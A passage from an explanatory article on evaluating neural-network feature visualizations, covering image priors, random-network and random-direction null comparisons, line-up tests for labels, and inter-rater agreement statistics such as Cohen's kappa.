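The sparse autoencoder feature that gave human figures, number 10331, did so at two of its three peaks. Steering had mostly produced plain grey-blue pictures for this feature, so the figures probably didn't come from the starting picture. At the third peak, the results were plain and resembled the starting picture. The activation there reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 and 3.4 at the other two, so the program may have failed to find what activates the feature at that stage. The plain images are therefore weak evidence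 of what the feature responds to there.

An ordinary channel, number 1214, gave butterfly-like shapes at one peak, but at the other two it gave noise that changed with the seed. Its activation reached 11.7, far above its normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, so the researchers concluded that the program was exciting the channel with patterns people cannot read.

The most interesting case is feature 9984, which gave diagonal strokes at every peak. Its top natural examples have no object in common, but they share a diagonal composition, which is hard to notice without the constructed images. This looks like a real discovery. But feature 15 also gave diagonal strokes while the researchers were tuning the method. Both features may respond to diagonals, or the method may tend to produce them. Counting how often diagonal strokes appear across many features would help decide between these explanations. The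 researchers also studied only one layer of one model.

### How researchers evaluate newer methods

Most evaluations measure whether the images look natural or clear, and a strong prior can make them look that way even when they aren't faithful to the unit. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because those methods would automatically score well on resemblance to photographs. Their own method, MACO, has a milder form of the same advantage, since it takes its magnitudes from photographs.

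The third measure was whether other classifiers recognize the class in an image. Six other classifiers recognized it in 82% to 97% of the images MACO made from one ResNet, and in 20% to 64% of those the older method made from the same network. This shows that the images contain class features that different networks share. But the measure would penalize a correct image of a feature that only the original network uses.

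*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) imitates real photographs instead of maximizing the activation. Its references are random photographs of the class or, for a unit in a middle layer, the patches of photographs most relevant to that unit. It adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that of the references. A further score reduces the weight of things that merely accompany the feature, such as grass behind an animal.

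CLIP identified the correct class for 67% of the images VITAL made from the classifier ResNet50, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. VITAL's images are impressively legible, but it had reference photographs of the right class to imitate. In one part of a study with 58 people, participants rated how well an image matched the photographs that activate a unit most, which is close to what VITAL had optimized. Giving VITAL references from the wrong class would show how much of the picture comes from the references.

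Görgün and colleagues also report that ResNet50 recognized only 29% of the MACO images made from it, far below the rates at which other classifiers recognized MACO images in Fel and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different networks and image sizes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the same prior evidently gives very different results in different settings.

Zhou and colleagues try to avoid extreme images by sampling from a distribution rather than searching for its peak:

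`q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))`

Here p(x) is how likely an image is according to a diffusion model, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β = 1, raising the activation by 2 makes an image about 7.4 times as likely. The methods were compared at similar activations on 100 features. Four people and two AI models described sets of images and rated their clarity from 1 to 4. The human raters gave the diffusion-based method 2.92 on average and MACO 1.92, and descriptions of the diffusion-based images also agreed slightly more. Matching the activations makes the comparison fairer, but neither result tests whether the descriptions are correct.

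*Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses a diffusion model to make pictures for brain regions and for units of artificial networks, then measures whether the pictures raise or lower the response as intended. For one unit, the ten photographs that activated it most showed green plants and insects, and the paper's pictures raised its activation more than an earlier method's did. Measuring the activation guards against attractive pictures that don't have the intended effect, but it doesn't identify which part of a picture is responsible.

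### Can the images tell similar directions apart?

A better test is to visualize directions that researchers already know to be different. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this with concept vectors, directions in a layer that supposedly represent a concept such as "car". They obtained these vectors from ResNet50 in several ways. One was to train a simple classifier to separate photographs with cars from those without. Another used outlines of the cars, so that the vector had to indicate where the car was in the photograph.

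The images did distinguish these two kinds of vector. Those for the classifier vectors had more background, such as roads around cars, water around boats, and grass around horses. An independent test supported this difference. Replacing the backgrounds of test photographs lowered the classifier vectors' accuracy from 83% to 55%, but the outline vectors' accuracy only from 63% to 59%.

They also trained vectors using only photographs that the first classifier had mistaken for the concept. For "car", the images for both the original vector and this deliberately wrong one showed vegetation and pieces of road. When they subtracted the part that the two vectors shared, this background became much less prominent. The image had therefore shown a mistake that could not be seen from the classifier's accuracy.

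However, a third kind of vector, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, typically gave images that looked the same as those for the classifier vectors. The two kinds of vector pointed in very similar directions, so the similarity of the images isn't necessarily a failure. The images failed more clearly for "building", where the vectors often relied on the upper corners of photographs, possibly to detect sky. The researchers found this by mapping the important regions in each photograph, and say that other visualization methods do not easily detect it. So activation maximization can show a large difference between directions but miss a small one that matters.

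### Real features that look like nothing

People usually treat a noisy image as a failure of the method, but the noise may be an accurate picture of what the network uses. The best evidence comes from adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each photograph. Adversarial training first looks for the small change to the photograph that increases the error most, and then reduces the error on the changed version:

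`minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]`

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a photograph, y for its label, δ for the change to the photograph, ε for the largest change allowed, and L for the error. This discourages the network from relying on small changes spread across thousands of pixels.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without adversarial training, then maximized their units' activations without any image prior. The ordinary network gave mostly meaningless patterns. The adversarially trained one gave recognizable patterns, and a given unit showed the same concept whether the optimization started from noise or from different photographs. The same concepts also appeared in the natural images that activated those units most. This agreement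 across starting points is more convincing than agreement under a strong prior, because there was no image prior to produce it.

The ordinary and adversarially trained networks have the same kinds of layers, so the checkerboard gradients can't fully explain the noise. Much of it must depend on what the ordinary network has learned. But the clear images come from the adversarially trained network, whose training discouraged it from using patterns that people can't see, so they don't show what the ordinary network represents.

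Such patterns may help a classifier. Engstrom and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and others, 2019) for the idea that imperceptible changes may fool a network by altering features that do predict the label. If so, a unit could respond to a pattern that helps identify dogs in ordinary photographs, and the most faithful image of that unit would still look like noise.

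Related evidence comes from model metamers, artificial images that produce nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a particular photograph. Unlike feature visualizations, they reproduce ordinary activations instead of pushing a unit to an extreme. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes experiments in which Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers from more than a dozen image networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could recognize some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6%). The same happened with spoken words in networks trained on sound. Adversarial training helped most, but it didn't make the metamers fully recognizable.

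These results show that a deep layer can respond to an unrecognizable image almost exactly as it does to a photograph. They rule out the idea that unreadable images arise only because activation maximization pushes units beyond their normal range. They don't show that the layer is insensitive to the visible object in the photograph, since the photograph produces the same activations.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognizable. But when the program had to match several networks at once, it could produce natural-looking metamers that people recognized. The paper's proposed explanation is that matching several networks favours what their shared task requires over the peculiarities of each. This is useful for studying what networks have in common, but understanding a particular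 network also requires knowing its peculiarities.

### Choosing a prior because the images are clear

Researchers usually adjust a prior until the images look good. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, for example, changed a setting only when the results were visibly better. For one sparse autoencoder feature, weaker random shifts and rotations produced a muddy texture, and stronger ones produced cables. The feature's top natural examples also contained cable-like structures, so the second image may well be accurate. But if a feature did represent a muddy texture, the same procedure would replace the accurate image with a clearer one of something else that also activates the feature.

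Zhou and colleagues' formula shows how strong this bias can be. Suppose a diffusion model assigns an unnatural pattern a probability a billion times lower than that of a photograph of a dog. With β = 1, the pattern becomes as likely as the dog only if it activates the feature about 20.7 more, because ln(10⁹) ≈ 20.7. The average activation in their comparison was only about 16. A feature could therefore respond much more strongly to the pattern than to dogs, and every sample would still show a dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

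Researchers can limit this bias by tuning the prior on one set of units and then applying it unchanged to others. They should also report how many units produced no readable image, and the activation the program reached for each. If the activation stayed low, the search probably failed. If it rose far above the unit's normal range and the image still looks like noise, the unit may respond to something that people can't see.

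## Would viewers also find a feature where there is none?

Changing the seed or the prior can expose patterns that the method put into an image, but not patterns that viewers read into it. A label is evidence of a feature only if viewers would be less likely to give it when the feature is absent. Researchers can check this with a null comparison, in which they run the same procedure where they know the claimed feature is absent. Suppose people see faces in 30% of the images made for a trained layer and in 28% of those made for an untrained network. The 30% is then hardly evidence that the layer has face units.

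*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a null comparison in neuroscience. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested each of the scan's many measurements without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests on pure noise will give about 50 false alarms. Someone who looks through 1,000 feature visualizations for meaningful ones also has many chances to be fooled, and doesn't know the false-alarm rate.

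### Choosing the null

Researchers can remove a feature in several ways, and each way rules out a different explanation of what viewers report.

| Null | What researchers change | What they can rule out if viewers find clearly less |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | They redraw every weight in the network | The prior, the optimizer, the network's layout and the viewers' imagination are enough to explain the reports |
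| One layer reset | They redraw the weights of one layer | The feature doesn't depend on what that layer learned |
| Random directions | They study arbitrary mixtures of a trained layer's channels | Any direction in the layer would look as meaningful as this unit |
| Shuffled pairings | They show an image with another unit's label or photographs | Viewers would accept almost any match |

A network with random weights is the most thorough null, but the image prior can distort the comparison. If activations in the random network are ten times smaller, the prior's penalty counts for ten times as much, and the images may come out blank for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing the new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. An image generator creates the opposite problem because it turns most codes into realistic pictures, so even a random unit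 would probably produce a picture that viewers can name.

Resetting one layer helps locate where the network learned a feature. The layer has to be the unit's own or an earlier one, because a unit's activation doesn't depend on later layers, so resetting those wouldn't change the image.

Shuffled pairings test the viewers more than the network. If people say that an image matches the wrong unit's photographs about as often as the right unit's, their agreement is weak evidence of what the unit represents. The Chapmans used the same idea. They paired drawings with symptoms at random, and students still reported relations between them.

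### Where the random-weights check comes from

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the check for a different kind of picture, the saliency map, which marks the pixels of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's output. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Activation maximization computes the same kind of gradient, but uses it to change the image instead of displaying it.

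Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained classifiers block by block, starting at the output, until every weight was random. They also randomized single layers. A saliency map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. Maps from plain gradients did, and so did maps from GradCAM, which show the regions where the last convolutional layer supports a class. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradient values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with GradCAM.

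The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. In a photograph of a bird, the edges outline the bird, so the map looks like a sensible explanation of why the classifier output "bird".

Some methods were harder to judge. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the photograph (or by its difference from a blank image), so people could still make out the bird in its maps after several blocks were randomized. The correlation between the old and new signed values had dropped to zero almost immediately, but looking at the maps would not have revealed this.

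Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

A failure can be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. In its modified tests, each image contained several objects and only one determined the correct answer. The maps from both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then differed visibly from those for a random network. If a photograph contains a single object, a good method and a bad one may both highlight it, so the test can do little to distinguish them.

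Feature visualization usually starts from noise, so there is no starting photograph to show through in the result. The image prior is what stays the same when the weights change, and the more information about photographs it encodes, the more it can contribute to a random unit's image.

### Random directions in a trained layer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions. They searched a set of images that the network had not trained on for those with the largest value of

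`⟨φ(x), v⟩`

where φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x and v is a direction. For a single unit, v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. For a random direction, every entry of v is random.

The researchers compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The images for a random direction had as much in common with one another as those for a unit. One random direction in the digit network, for example, seemed to respond most strongly to digits with a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the layer as a whole rather than to its individual units.

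However, they judged the images themselves, by eye, so the experiment can't show whether most directions are meaningful or whether people can find something in common among almost any ten images. It also used only natural images, so it doesn't show how random directions look when a program constructs the image.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the eye with a measurement. They collected images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, such as "lamp", "leg" and "striped". For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with the places where a concept appeared:

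`overlap score = area in both ÷ area in either`

"Network Dissection" counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the match scored above 0.04, which is a low threshold. The paper then replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixing was a rotation, which preserves all the information in the layer, so later layers could undo it and give exactly the same answers. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

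The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the rotation ten times on each of two networks and found that interpretability dropped in both. So the individual channels were easier to interpret than arbitrary directions, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had thought. But when the researchers retrained the later layers, the network was almost as accurate with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%).

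A fifth of the concepts still had a detector after the rotation. A researcher counting the meaningful units in a layer should therefore compare that count with the number found among random directions, rather than with zero.

A random-direction test can show that a unit is special, but it is a poor measure of how often viewers see things that aren't there, because random directions aren't free of features. In a layer with 256 channels, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√256, or 0.06, with any one channel, so it contains a little of each. If one feature is much stronger than the others, it may still dominate the image, and a viewer who names it is right. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped similar activations and found directions whose top images resembled one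 another more than those of single neurons did.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether a phrase described most of the image patches that activated a unit. In the last convolutional layer, among units that people could interpret at all, raters accepted 71% of the program's phrases and 91% of phrases that other people had written. These figures would be more informative alongside the acceptance rate for phrases shuffled among units. If raters accepted "striped" for 40% of units chosen at random, 71% would be much less impressive than if they accepted it for 5%.

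### What human studies have compared with

There appears to be no published experiment in which people interpreted feature visualizations without knowing which came from random networks or random directions. Human studies have used other baselines. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants chose between two images, and the baseline was the 50% expected from guessing. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) included a condition with no reference images. A 2026 control experiment, discussed later with the other prediction experiments, gave people uninformative reference images.

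These baselines can show whether images help people with a task, but not how often viewers would confidently name a feature in an image from a network that had learned nothing.

Klindt and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they ask whether untrained image networks also have interpretable directions. But they use natural images rather than feature visualizations, and a program that measures how similar images look instead of human viewers. The program's choices matched people's only moderately, and only for early layers, so it can't stand in for people judging whether an image from a late layer shows a "dog's face".

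### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

The most extensive recent null comparisons concern sparse autoencoders for language models. In these studies, one language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and a model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

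In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and then trained autoencoders on them as usual. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

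As a control, they also fed the trained network new random noise in place of each word every time it occurred, which kept it from recognizing repeated words. Scores fell close to chance, so the judge was not accepting every description, and features from the random networks did follow something in the text.

The features found in random networks were mostly simple, tending to respond to one word or a few in early and late layers alike. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference. However, earlier work on one-layer transformers found clearly better scores for trained networks, and autoencoders for chess-playing networks recovered much more meaningful structure when the network was trained.

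Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, keeping the language model trained and making part of the autoencoder random. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values, and another fixed the weights that decide when each feature is active. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or above. It scored about 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders and 0.5 for guessing.

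The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. Its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by about 37 degrees. The main model has 2,304 numbers per layer, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. After turning 37 degrees towards that feature, it can reach about 0.6, so training could change these directions substantially. The stricter baselines did worse. With the activation weights frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, and both strict baselines explained roughly 60% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for full training.

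Still, a score that barely drops under such restrictions is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this more directly with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

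Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the autoencoders themselves. The interpretability scores in both studies come from language models that judged passages of text, not from people who looked at images. The results still matter for feature visualization because activation maximization will produce an image for any direction an autoencoder supplies, whether or not the network uses that direction.

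### A random network can preserve real structure

A readable feature in a random network isn't necessarily a false alarm. Heap and colleagues point out that random weights may preserve structure that was already in the input. Suppose the input x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer with random weights W gives

`Wx = (WD)z`

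The same few features are active, but in new directions.

In the earlier example, fur, wheels and grass gave activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If the rows of W are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the new activations are (1, 3), (2, 1) and (2.1, 2.8). These still point in three distinct directions, which an autoencoder could find. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks seemed to preserve this kind of structure, and possibly strengthen it.

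Image networks give similar evidence. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) used an untrained network to reproduce the textures of given images. The paper notes that if an untrained network gives the same visualization as a trained one, the visualization reveals the architecture rather than the training. *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (2022) examined which pictures networks treat as similar. Random networks relied mostly on colour and brightness, whereas trained networks used attributes such as age, gender and accessories.

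*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how widely different networks share the same dimensions. Among untrained networks, the more widely shared dimensions better predicted which object people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.67). The correlation between how widely a dimension was shared and how well it predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex was only 0.06 among untrained networks, compared with 0.74 among trained ones.

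So if a viewer calls a random unit's image "mostly green", the label may be true. Researchers can test whether it predicts the unit's activation on new photographs. If it does, the viewer found something real that the network did not have to learn; otherwise, the label came from projection or an artifact of the method. Only labels that fail this test should count towards the false-alarm rate, but either result counts against a claim that training produced the feature.

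### What the dead salmon paper proposes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical inference from limited evidence, and that researchers should test it as one. Its basic test repeats the analysis on B randomized networks and computes

`p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)`

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the trained network is no different from the random ones.

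An experiment with the language model BERT shows how much it matters to compare a trained network with randomized ones. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of a text from a layer's activations. Probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

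The paper's larger concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. "Dog's face" and "dark spots on brown" might describe channel 212's image equally well, and neither a comparison with random networks nor more evidence of the same kind can show which is correct. Researchers need a test for which the explanations predict different results, such as measuring the channel's response to spots in a different arrangement.

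It asks researchers to report:

- what they are explaining, for which inputs, what kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error
- how much the chosen explanation leaves unexplained
- whether other explanations fit equally well, and if so, which
- how far the result varies with seeds, datasets and choices of analysis
- how it compares with a suitable null
- whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain open

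Many of these nulls take little work, because a program can rotate a layer's activations or shuffle labels without retraining the network. Nulls for feature visualization take more work, since each null image needs its own optimization and a person to look at it.

The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. The first exemption seems right for someone who browses feature visualizations for ideas, but it is easy to abuse, because other researchers can cite a suggested label as if it were a finding. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already warned that looking at visualizations can "serve as a Rorschach test for a researcher". They too accept intuition as a starting point, but want researchers to turn it into a hypothesis and state what result would count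 against that hypothesis.

### A line-up test

Statisticians face a similar problem when they look for patterns in graphs. In 2009 Buja and colleagues proposed the line-up, in which a viewer tries to pick out a plot of the real data hidden among 19 plots of data simulated without the pattern. If the real data also lack the pattern, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the right plot. In another exercise, which they called the Rorschach, viewers look only at simulated plots and learn how much apparent structure chance can produce.

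For channel 212, a line-up could work like this:

1. One group of people looks at images of the channel and agrees on a label, say "dog's face".
2. The researchers publicly record the label, the null, the number of viewers and the analysis. This is preregistration, and it prevents them from changing the label or the rules when they see the results.
3. They make a new image of the channel from a new seed, and 19 decoys with the same prior, optimizer and number of steps. The decoys might come from random networks, random directions or other channels. They keep every image, including the ugly ones.
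4. New viewers see the 20 images in random order and pick the one that best fits "dog's face". Neither they nor the person running the session knows which one is real.

Blinding matters because a label can reveal the expected answer. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the part of their study where raters knew the class an image was supposed to show. In a line-up, viewers can know the label because they judge all 20 images against it, so it doesn't reveal which one to pick.

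The real image might still stand out for an irrelevant reason. If the decoys come from random networks and are mostly grey noise, viewers will pick the only colourful picture, whatever the label. A second group should see the same images with a wrong label, such as "teapot". If they choose the real image equally often, the label "dog's face" did not affect the first group's choices.

Suppose 3 of 10 viewers pick the real image. If their choices are independent and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being right, the probability of three or more correct picks is

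`1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹ − 45 · 0.05² · 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.012`

So three correct picks would be surprising, even though the other seven viewers were wrong. Viewers guessing at random would make two or more correct picks about 9% of the time, so two would not be surprising.

### When viewers share a line-up

The viewers' choices are often not independent. Suppose all ten see the same 20 images, and the real one is no more dog-like than the decoys. One of the 20 will still look most like a dog by chance, and viewers will tend to agree on which. If they all choose it, either all ten are right or none are. That image has a 1 in 20 chance of being the real one, so the probability of three or more correct picks is 0.05, about four times as high as if the viewers had chosen independently.

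The probability can be higher still. Ten viewers can give three or more picks to at most three of the 20 images, so the probability that the real image is one of them is at most 3 in 20, or 0.15, whatever the pattern of agreement.

Giving every viewer different decoys doesn't solve the problem, because the real image stays the same. If it happens to look unusually dog-like, viewers will pick it over many sets of decoys. If viewers always agree on which image is the most dog-like, they will make three or more correct picks by chance about 7% of the time.

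One solution is to test ten unrelated units, with a different viewer and different decoys for each. Three correct picks then have a probability of about 0.012, but the result applies to the ten labels as a group. To test a single unit, researchers need more decoys rather than more viewers. They can ask people to rate how well each image fits the label, average the ratings for each image, and use the averages in the formula for p above, with decoys in place of random networks. The lowest possible p is 0.05 with 19 decoys and 0.01 with 99, however many people take part.

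### Interpreting a pass or a failure

A pass shows that the image fits the label better than the decoys do, by more than chance would explain, but the label may still be wrong. Suppose channel 212 responds only to brown fur, and a prior learned from photographs adds the eyes. If no decoy contains fur, nearly every viewer will pick the real image for "dog's face". The same would happen if viewers saw a face in a chance arrangement of dark spots. Researchers can repeat the test with "brown fur" or "dark spots" as the label. If these pass too, the line-up gives no reason to prefer "dog's face".

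What a pass shows also depends on the decoys. A pass against images from random networks suggests that training contributed to the dog-like appearance, while a pass against images from other channels in the same layer suggests that the label fits this channel better than most. Neither result shows how the channel responds to photographs of dogs.

A pass means less if the researchers tried many units and reported only the successes. With 20 meaningless labels and a threshold of 0.05, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Preregistration helps only if it covers the whole list of units and the researchers report every result.

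A failed test can also mislead. If a label gives each viewer a 30% chance of picking the real image, six times the chance rate, ten independent viewers will still make fewer than three correct picks 38% of the time. And if the decoys come from other channels of an ImageNet classifier, several may also show dogs, because ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds. Viewers could then pick a decoy that looks more like a dog than the real image does, even though the label is accurate.

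The constructed image may also be a bad example of what the unit responds to. Leavitt and Morcos recount Ferenc Huszár's case of a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like television static. A program that searches for the single best input may produce a plain grey square. Viewers asked to find "static" in a line-up would not choose the grey square, even though "static" correctly describes what the neuron responds to.

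## Do different viewers see the same thing, and what does their agreement prove?

A line-up tests a label that someone has already chosen. If another viewer would have chosen a different label for the same image, there was little reason to test the first label in particular. Researchers therefore ask several people to describe or rate each image and measure how much they agree.

### Correcting for chance

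The simplest measure is the percentage of images on which two people give the same answer, but it can be high even if neither of them looks at the images. Suppose two raters say whether each of 100 feature visualizations contains a recognizable object:

| | Rater B: object | Rater B: no object |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: object | 82 | 8 |
| Rater A: no object | 8 | 2 |

Two viewers agree on 84 of 100 images. But each says "object" for 90% of the images, so if their answers were unrelated, we would expect both to say "object" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both to say "no object" for 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Their agreement is therefore only two percentage points above the 82% expected by chance.

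Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

`κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)`

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

A slightly higher percentage agreement can come with a far higher kappa. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged whether interpretations of 40 sparse autoencoder features were plausible. They agreed on 92.5% of the features, with a kappa of .826. These figures imply that chance agreement was only about 57%, because the researchers used both answers fairly often.

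### When one answer dominates

If the two raters in the table had each said "object" half the time and still agreed on 84 images, kappa would have been 0.68 instead of 0.11. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a flaw in kappa. Critics object that it gives raters a lower score because most of the images contain objects, which the raters can't control. Some prefer Gwet's AC1, which computes chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of "object" answers. That gives 18% chance agreement in the example and a score of about 0.80. Defenders of kappa reply that raters who nearly always give the same answer have not shown that they can tell the two kinds of image apart.

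The defenders seem right about feature visualization, because researchers ask raters in order to find out which units have a recognizable object. When one of these raters said "no object", the other agreed 2 times out of 10, and chance alone would have produced 1. But with so few cases, we can't conclude that the raters are unable to tell the difference. It would be better to add images that probably contain no object, such as ones made for a random network, than to argue about the formula. Researchers can also publish the whole table of answers.

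### Statistics for other kinds of data

| Statistic | Suitable data |
|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters sort the same images into categories |
| Weighted kappa | As above, but the categories have an order, so a near miss counts for less |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters per image, always the same number, sort images into categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters give categories or numbers, and some ratings may be missing |
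| Intraclass correlation | Raters give numbers, such as clarity from 1 to 7 |

Researchers can use more than one measure of agreement. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), people judged whether short texts expressed ambition or envy. The paper reports Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters, which would reveal a single rater who disagreed with the others, and a Fleiss' kappa of .75 for the group.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

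`α = 1 − D_o / D_e`

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same image, and D_e is the average difference between two ratings drawn from the whole pool, whichever images they belong to. For categories, the difference is 0 if the ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference, so ratings of 1 and 4 count as nine times as far apart as ratings of 3 and 4. In the 100-image example, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's main advantage is that it can be calculated when some ratings are missing, which is normal when each volunteer sees only part of a large set of images.

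The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images:

`ICC = variance between images / (variance between images + all other variance)`

The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different results for the same ratings. If one rater always scores images a point higher than another, the consistency version ignores the gap, while the absolute-agreement version counts it as error. There are also separate versions for a single rater's scores and for a group's average, and the group version can be excellent even when individual raters agree poorly.

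### How averaging hides disagreement

Suppose that 100 people rate how dog-like each image is, and that the ratings of any two people correlate only .10 on average. About a tenth of the variation in one person's ratings is then common to everyone, and the rest is individual. Averaging over n people keeps the common part and divides the variance of the individual part by n. The reliability of the average is

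`n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r) = (100 × 0.10) / (1 + 99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.92`

where r is the mean correlation between two raters. Another 100 people would produce nearly the same averages, although any two individuals barely agree. In practice, a single researcher often looks at an image and writes down a label. The relevant figure for that researcher is .10.

In *Rorschach scores in applied clinical practice*, Meyer, Hsiao and colleagues (2013) asked 246 experienced clinicians from 26 countries how valid they thought individual Rorschach scores were. The combined judgments were very reliable, with a mean Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of a total or average, of .95. Yet any two clinicians agreed only to a limited extent. If all 246 had rated every score, a mean correlation of about .07 between pairs of clinicians would have been enough to produce that alpha.

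The pooled judgments were still informative, since they broadly matched what research had found about the scores' validity. But some clinicians may have known the older research. Meyer and colleagues also recruited participants through other participants, so the clinicians may have had similar training.

Pooling different scores can hide disagreement too. In *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System*, Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2001) criticized a meta-analysis of how consistently people score the Rorschach. The meta-analysis combined 23 scores for what in the blot prompted a response, such as its colour or shading, and reported an overall kappa of .85. A later study examined the scores separately. Kappa was .553 in one sample for Vista, which records that a person saw depth in the shading, and .698 and .589 in two samples for Shading.

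According to Wood and colleagues, about half the scores in the Rorschach's Comprehensive System had a reliability below .85, and between 9% and 25% of those in the later study fell below .60. The subscales of a standard intelligence test had a median reliability above .95. The later study used proficient scorers, and nobody knew how consistently ordinary clinicians scored the test at work. An average kappa for a whole network could likewise hide poor agreement about some kinds of unit.

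A majority vote hides disagreement between viewers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), three people judged which of two sets of photographs looked more focused on one thing, and the majority decided. Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, and they would be unanimous a quarter of the time if they flipped coins. The share of unanimous decisions is therefore worth reporting alongside the majority results.

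### Comparing labels in words

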